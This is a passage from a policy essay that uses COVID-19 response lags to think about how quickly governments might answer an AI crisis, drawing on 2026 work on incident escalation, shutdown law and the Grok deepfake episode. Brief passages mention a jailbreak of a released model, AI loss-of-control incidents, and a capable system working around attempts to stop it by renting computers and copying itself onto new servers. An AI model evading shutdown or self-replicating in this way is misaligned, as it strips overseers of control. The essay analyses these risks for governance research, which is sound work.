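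For urgent cases, Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company first send a brief notice that an incident has occurred, then a full report once it has dealt with the incident. On 20 July OpenAI could have sent such a notice within hours, naming Hugging Face and the models involved, even though its full technical report took another five weeks. Foreign governments would have received the notice only if the first government to get it had chosen to pass it on.

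## What the COVID-19 spread implies for an AI crisis

If several governments received a warning about a dangerous AI system on the same day, the COVID-19 record could suggest how long they might take to act. But an AI crisis has no first patient and no lockdown, so the comparison would first need equivalents for both.

What the differences in COVID-19 response times imply for an AI crisis depends on the kind of crisis. In one scenario, a single company runs a model on its own servers, and users discover a fault, such as a phrasing that makes the model help with an attack. In the other, a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone can download and run it. People in dozens of countries have copies before anyone notices that the model can break into hospital networks.

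### Cases, measures and governments

| | COVID-19 in 2020 | Fault in one company's hosted model | Harmful open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start event | First confirmed case in a country | First confirmed misuse, or the day the company confirms the fault | Release of the weights, or the first attack traced to the model |
| End event | Stringency Index above 80 | The company fixes or withdraws the model | Download sites and cloud providers refuse the model, and likely targets repair their systems |
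| Who has to act | Each government, for its own population | The company or its home government | Governments wherever someone could run the model, and wherever it could do harm |
| Daily count | Confirmed cases and deaths | The company's private logs | None |

The International Health Regulations require governments to report a few diseases, such as smallpox, after a single case. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for AI. Under its criteria, some incidents call for international coordination even if nobody has been hurt yet. These include a model helping with a biological or nuclear weapon, a model's weights leaking from the company, and a developer losing control of its system. Of the ten incidents used to test the criteria, five qualified for international escalation, two for an alert and three for neither.

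Harm that builds up gradually has no obvious first case. At the peak of an episode in early 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images of people an hour without their consent. Any one image would have scored too low to trigger an alarm. Gomez and colleagues therefore propose assessing incidents with the same cause together. For continuous harms, such as chatbots worsening some users' mental illness, they propose raising the alarm when the rate changes abnormally. This resembles measuring a government's response time from the country's hundredth COVID-19 case instead of its first.

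Defining the end event for an AI crisis takes more than a new list of policies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) matches responses to an incident's severity, and for Class 1 incidents it lists shutting down or dividing networks, denying the system computing power and coordinating internationally. Averaging these measures into an index, as the Stringency Index does with COVID-19 policies, would be misleading because one order to the right company could achieve more than all the other measures combined.

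Many governments may also lack the legal power to give that order. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined 40 legal and policy instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping an AI system, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when the system could restart. Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm. In about 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. A tracker of AI responses would therefore probably contain many censored lags, although the incidents vary too widely to use 80% as the expected failure rate in a severe crisis.

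### A fault in one company's model

Two sources track government responses to the Grok episode, much as the COVID-19 trackers did for the pandemic but on a smaller scale. *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) records what each government did up to 16 January. *Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) continues the record to mid-February. The lags below are counted from 3 January, when Reuters reported a flood of sexualised AI deepfakes on the social network X.

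| Government | First dated step | Lag in days | Strictest step listed | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Formal notice to X | −1 | Formal notice to X | −1 |
| France | Prosecutors confirm an investigation | −1 | Search of X's Paris office, in a wider investigation | 31 |
| Britain | Regulator demands an explanation | 2 | Formal investigation | 9 |
| European Commission | Order to keep documents | 5 | Formal investigation | 23 |
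| Indonesia | Block on Grok | 7 | Block on Grok | 7 |
| Malaysia | Block on Grok | 8 | Block on Grok | 8 |

India and France responded first if any formal step counts, but Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, according to the German broadcaster DW. Malaysia blocked it a day later, and the other four governments in the table had not done so by mid-February. The start event is also debatable. Australia's online safety regulator had been receiving reports about Grok since late 2025, so all of these lags would be longer if measured from the first complaint.

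A more important difference from 2020 is that the company could end the danger itself. On 14 January, 11 days after the Reuters report, xAI restricted image editing. Statisticians would call this a competing event, because it reduced other governments' reason to block Grok before they had done so. It would therefore be a mistake to treat Britain as a slow government that hadn't yet reached the threshold. The restriction may not have protected everyone equally, since xAI said it was blocking some images only where they were illegal and didn't name the countries.

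The company's home government can often do more than all the others. In June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from two of its most capable models. One had been released to the public three days earlier, and someone had demonstrated a way around its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Perez, it restored access in stages and made the public model available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

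One government thus stopped a model in every country within three days of its release. The quickest quarter of countries took much longer to reach a strict response to COVID-19. But the same government had been slow to respond to Grok. By 16 January, Hendrix and Jahangir had found no official response from any federal regulator, although California's attorney general had begun to investigate.

The June order also shows a risk for other countries, which is that a home government could protect its own population first or keep a dangerous capability for itself. The order applied only to foreigners, and Americans lost access only because the company couldn't separate them from foreign users. Foreign governments can block a service within their own borders, but that does little if someone abroad is using the model to attack them.

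### A model that anyone can run

Governments can't shut down an AI model once its weights have been openly released. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) analyses how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable hard drive. Nobody has found a way to prove that every copy of a model is gone, so a government that had deleted its copies couldn't convince a rival that it had.

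*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), an earlier paper by Barnett and two co-authors, makes the same distinction. It describes shutdown as fairly straightforward if a system is confined to data centres, and much harder once it has spread to personal computers.

Governments would still have some control, because most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. This would help more against an attacker who needs thousands of copies of the model working at once, since that takes a lot of computing power and cloud companies might notice and refuse to provide it. But if the attacker needs only one good answer about a pathogen, a single small cluster is enough. Even a perfect crackdown on data centres would then come too late, and governments would have to protect the targets instead.

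A useful measure of response time for this scenario would therefore include how long it takes to put protections in place, as well as restrictions. If the model attacks hospital software, the date when most hospitals have installed a fix matters more than the date when a government bans the model. A tracker of laws would not record the date of the fix, just as the Stringency Index did not record the capacity of South Korea's laboratories.

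### Five governments, or ten

A crisis that several governments must answer raises a problem that country averages hide. A quarter of the countries in Ma and colleagues' data passed an index of 80 within 12 days of their first case, half within 20 and three quarters within 33. Let F(t) be the share that had acted by day t. If n governments act independently, then:

Chance that all have acted = F(t)^n

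Chance that at least one has acted = 1 − (1 − F(t))^n

The chance that five governments all act within 33 days is 0.75^5, or about 24%. For ten, it is about 6%. But the chance that at least one of ten acts within 12 days is 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%.

The results change if all governments act on the same, uncertain date. They also change if the quartiles leave out governments that never passed 80, which they probably do. The last column shows the results if those governments made up a third of all countries, in which case only a sixth of all countries had acted by day 12 and half by day 33.

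| Outcome | Independent | In perfect step | Independent, and a third never act |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of five act within 33 days | 24% | 75% | 3% |
| All of ten act within 33 days | 6% | 75% | 0.1% |
| At least eight of ten act within 33 days | 53% | 75% | 5% |
| At least one of ten acts within 12 days | 94% | 25% | 84% |

When governments act together, a response from every government is far more likely, but an early first response is far less likely. If every government waits for the others, either all of them respond or none do. Governments that never act make a complete response almost impossible but hardly affect the chance that another government acts early.

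The slowest government matters when a gap in one country undoes the work of the others. If nine governments make their cloud companies refuse to run a harmful model and the tenth doesn't, attackers can rent computers in the tenth country. The first government to act is enough when its action removes the danger everywhere, as when a company's home government has a hosted model withdrawn. But if the government with authority over the company is slow, quick action by governments without that authority can't replace it.

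Both situations can occur in the same incident. In May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry locked computers around the world and demanded ransoms. That evening, an independent security researcher stopped its spread by buying a web address, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026). This helped every country at once. But the repair Microsoft had released two months earlier for the underlying flaw protected only those who had installed it, and many British hospitals hadn't.

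If one actor is enough, each may also leave the job to another. Perez describes a man who was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026 and later died. Passengers went past him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, though any of them could have. The formula for the probability that at least one actor responds assumes that nobody is less likely to act because others could, and it would have put the probability of someone pressing the button close to 100%.

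These percentages are not forecasts, because the lags come from an epidemic and end with an event that has no AI equivalent. The formulas also treat governments as random draws, whereas the outcome of an AI crisis may depend on whether the United States and China are among those that act. For ten governments, the chance that all have acted reaches 50% when about 93% of countries have acted (because 0.93^10 is about 0.5). The quartiles don't cover that part of the distribution, where the COVID-19 data are weakest.

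The figures that treat countries' responses as independent probably make a complete response look harder than it would be. Most of the variation in lags in 2020 came from when countries found the virus, while governments adopted strict measures within a few weeks of one another. An AI model on the internet can reach every country on the same day. If it did, lags would vary much less, and governments copying each other would narrow the differences further. However, governments with later outbreaks in 2020 could watch Italy first, an advantage no government would have in a simultaneous crisis.

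### Krakovna's comparison and its critics

The best-known version of this comparison is *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), which AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna wrote in the first months of the pandemic. Krakovna examined what the response to COVID-19 implied for a gradual arrival of advanced AI. She defined "slow takeoff" as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Many people find a slow takeoff reassuring because society would have time to learn from weaker systems, notice warning signs and agree that there was a problem.

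Krakovna argued that the pandemic had offered all of these advantages and most institutions had wasted them. Governments had the experience of SARS, but applied its lessons badly to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China, but most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March, people were dismissing the virus as no worse than flu. Acting in time meant acting before there was agreement and risking looking foolish. Krakovna concluded that unless institutions improved, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one.

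The dates when governments acted support the point about warning signs. But the claim about SARS fits Europe better than it fits Taiwan or South Korea, which had changed their laws after earlier epidemics.

Readers who replied to the essay raised several objections. One argued that most institutions had acted on COVID-19 within roughly two months, from mid-January to mid-March, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough if the important decisions about AI stretched over years. The same reader admitted that a slow AI takeoff might never produce a moment of crisis like the one that made governments hurry.

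That reader also expected AI to raise fewer new problems than the pandemic had. Developers can find and fix the causes of bad behaviour in weaker systems if those causes stay much the same as systems grow stronger. Another reader answered that governments had failed in 2020 at things they already understood, such as stocking masks, and the first reader accepted this. Someone else predicted that AI risk would become politicised, and that a dangerous system would easily find people to help it block an effective response.

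The most useful objection for interpreting response lags was that the pandemic looked more like a fast takeoff, since the virus appeared suddenly. Krakovna replied that the essay had started as a comparison with a takeoff lasting months, and that the 2020 response was most relevant to that case, while the state of preparations before 2020 was most relevant to a slow takeoff. This seems right, because a response lag measures how governments behave once an emergency has begun. It is therefore evidence about an acute AI crisis, but weak evidence about how governments would handle ten years of gradual change.

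Krakovna said at the time that the pandemic had only slightly changed her estimate of the risk from AI. She later added that Britain had put off a lockdown against the Alpha variant for political reasons, and that several countries had banned travel over Omicron when it was already spreading locally. But measures against Omicron generally came faster than those against the original virus, which she took as a hopeful sign that institutions improve with practice, at least on dangers that resemble earlier ones. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a later forum essay, also bases its comparison on the whole pandemic instead of the opening months. It leaves out scenarios in which AI takes control within weeks, where a government's first response would matter most.

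More recent work focuses more on institutions than on takeoff. Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the London research institute Chatham House, think binding international rules on AI are unlikely until a crisis forces governments to agree. They compare COVID-19 with the WannaCry cyberattack and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to stricter rules for banks. They argue that crises tend to produce lasting cooperation when the harm falls on all major powers, the cause is clear, and respected institutions with authority already exist. They call the pandemic "the failure mode that AI crisis governance must avoid", because people disputed its origins, distrusted experts and blamed each other.

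The pandemic response looks less bad when judged on speed alone than on what governments built afterwards, because nearly every government took strong measures in the same fortnight without any treaty forcing it to. A similar AI crisis could produce quick emergency action everywhere and still leave no lasting agreement. If the fault were in a hosted model, the cause would be clear and a company would have the authority to fix it, but the harm might fall mostly on countries that don't control the company. The open-weight scenario would meet even fewer of the conditions if nobody could prove which model the attackers had used.

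*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that AI will be harder to coordinate on than disease or nuclear accidents. AI incidents don't fall into neat categories. For example, a cyberattack may become a biosafety problem if it disables a laboratory's controls. Health and nuclear agencies also built trust over decades of smaller emergencies, and there may not be that much time to build it for AI.

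### Spread, secrecy and control

WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. When an attack spreads that fast, responding in 12 days is no better than responding in 33, and only defences already in place will help. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* makes the same point about AI agents, which can act with little or no human involvement and so could turn a failure into a crisis faster than people can respond. Some AI crises would be slower. The misuse of Grok built up over weeks, and criminals might need months to learn what an open-weight model can do.

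In an AI crisis, the lack of a daily count of harm may matter as much as speed. COVID-19 case numbers in 2020 were poor but public, so leaders could expect blame if their country compared badly with others. During an AI crisis, the only good figures may be in one company's logs, or may not exist. A government that can't see how much harm there is has less reason to act, and voters are less likely to punish it for waiting if they can't compare it with its neighbours.

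Unlike a virus, an AI system may also plan ways to avoid being stopped. Perez warns that a capable system could work around attempts to interrupt it, and Barnett considers future models that rent computers and copy themselves onto new servers. A hosted model that could do this could create something like the open-weight scenario before any government has assessed the first report.

Restricting an AI model, however, need not close schools and shops or confine anyone to their home, and it is easy to reverse. Malaysia's regulator announced on 23 January that it had restored access to Grok, 12 days after blocking it, once X had added safeguards. If a false alarm does so much less harm, governments should be willing to act on weaker evidence than they needed for a lockdown. A repair to a hosted model also reaches every user at once, whereas ending a wave of infections required millions of people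 to change their behaviour.

This advantage will probably shrink. Barnett expects restraint to require greater sacrifices as economies, armies and daily life come to depend on AI. Withdrawing Anthropic's models in June also took them away from people using them to defend computer networks. During the WannaCry attack, some British hospital organisations switched off their own systems as a precaution because central advice hadn't reached them soon enough, so both the attack and the response to it disrupted care.

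An order to stop a model is harder to assess when similar models are available. Anthropic argued in June that other public models had comparable abilities. If so, the order caused its customers little disruption because they could easily switch, but it was also less useful because people with bad intentions could switch too. To remove the capability, a government would have had to stop several companies' models, which would again have required getting everyone to act.

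A single government's response can also depend on having many capabilities ready at once. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) lists 65 things a government might need to be able to do in an AI crisis, such as cutting off computing power, and rates 13 of them against a range of scenarios. By its ratings, governments generally couldn't improvise 12 of the 13 in time. Some scenarios involving a loss of control required 12 at once. If each of 12 capabilities were 90% likely to be ready, independently of the others, the chance of having them all would be 0.9^12, or about 28%. The ratings are preliminary, with at most two per capability, but Britain's contact tracing in February 2020 shows how a missing capability can undermine a plan.

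### Six weeks, then two

The timing of government responses to COVID-19 in 2020 gives reasons for both hope and pessimism about an AI crisis. Most governments took more than six weeks after WHO's emergency declaration to impose strong measures, but then nearly all of them did so within about two weeks.

On a hopeful reading, governments can act together very quickly once the same threat alarms them all. They did so during COVID-19 without a treaty, identical institutions or even similar outbreaks. They could converge even faster in an AI crisis, because the decisive step might be an order to a handful of companies, and the United States has already shown that it can give one within days.

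A pessimistic interpretation is that the official alarm didn't produce this convergence. Governments acted after COVID-19 had filled hospitals in Italy, a rich European country, and by then it was spreading widely. If governments also wait for serious harm in a rich country before they respond to an AI crisis, the six weeks between the alarm and the response are the more relevant figure. Some AI systems could do most of their damage in that time.

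The bleak reading is more convincing for the open-weight scenario, where the harm may be hard to attribute and the first visible disaster would come after copies of the model had spread. The hopeful reading is more plausible for a fault in a hosted model, provided that the company or its home government wants to act. Neither reading justifies assuming that the period would be six weeks again. A blackout across several countries could alarm every government within an hour, while a slow rise in successful fraud might not alarm them for a year.

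To shorten the first stage, Mengesha proposes that governments, AI companies, cloud providers and operators of critical infrastructure file plans in advance with a public registry, stating what they would do if certain things happened. Officials could then find the gaps before a crisis. In experiments based on climate agreements, people contributed much less to preventing a disaster when they didn't know how close it was, partly because they stopped expecting others to contribute. With filed plans, each government would at least know what the others intended.

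A plan is easy to write but may be expensive to carry out, so Mengesha suggests that companies post bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act. It is less clear who would collect a bond from the United States or China. The registry would also help only if someone recognised that the condition in a filed plan had occurred. Still, WHO's January 2020 declaration came with advice but no deadlines, and each government had to decide from scratch what the declaration required. A filed plan could have named the official responsible for expanding testing and the date by which the expansion had to start.
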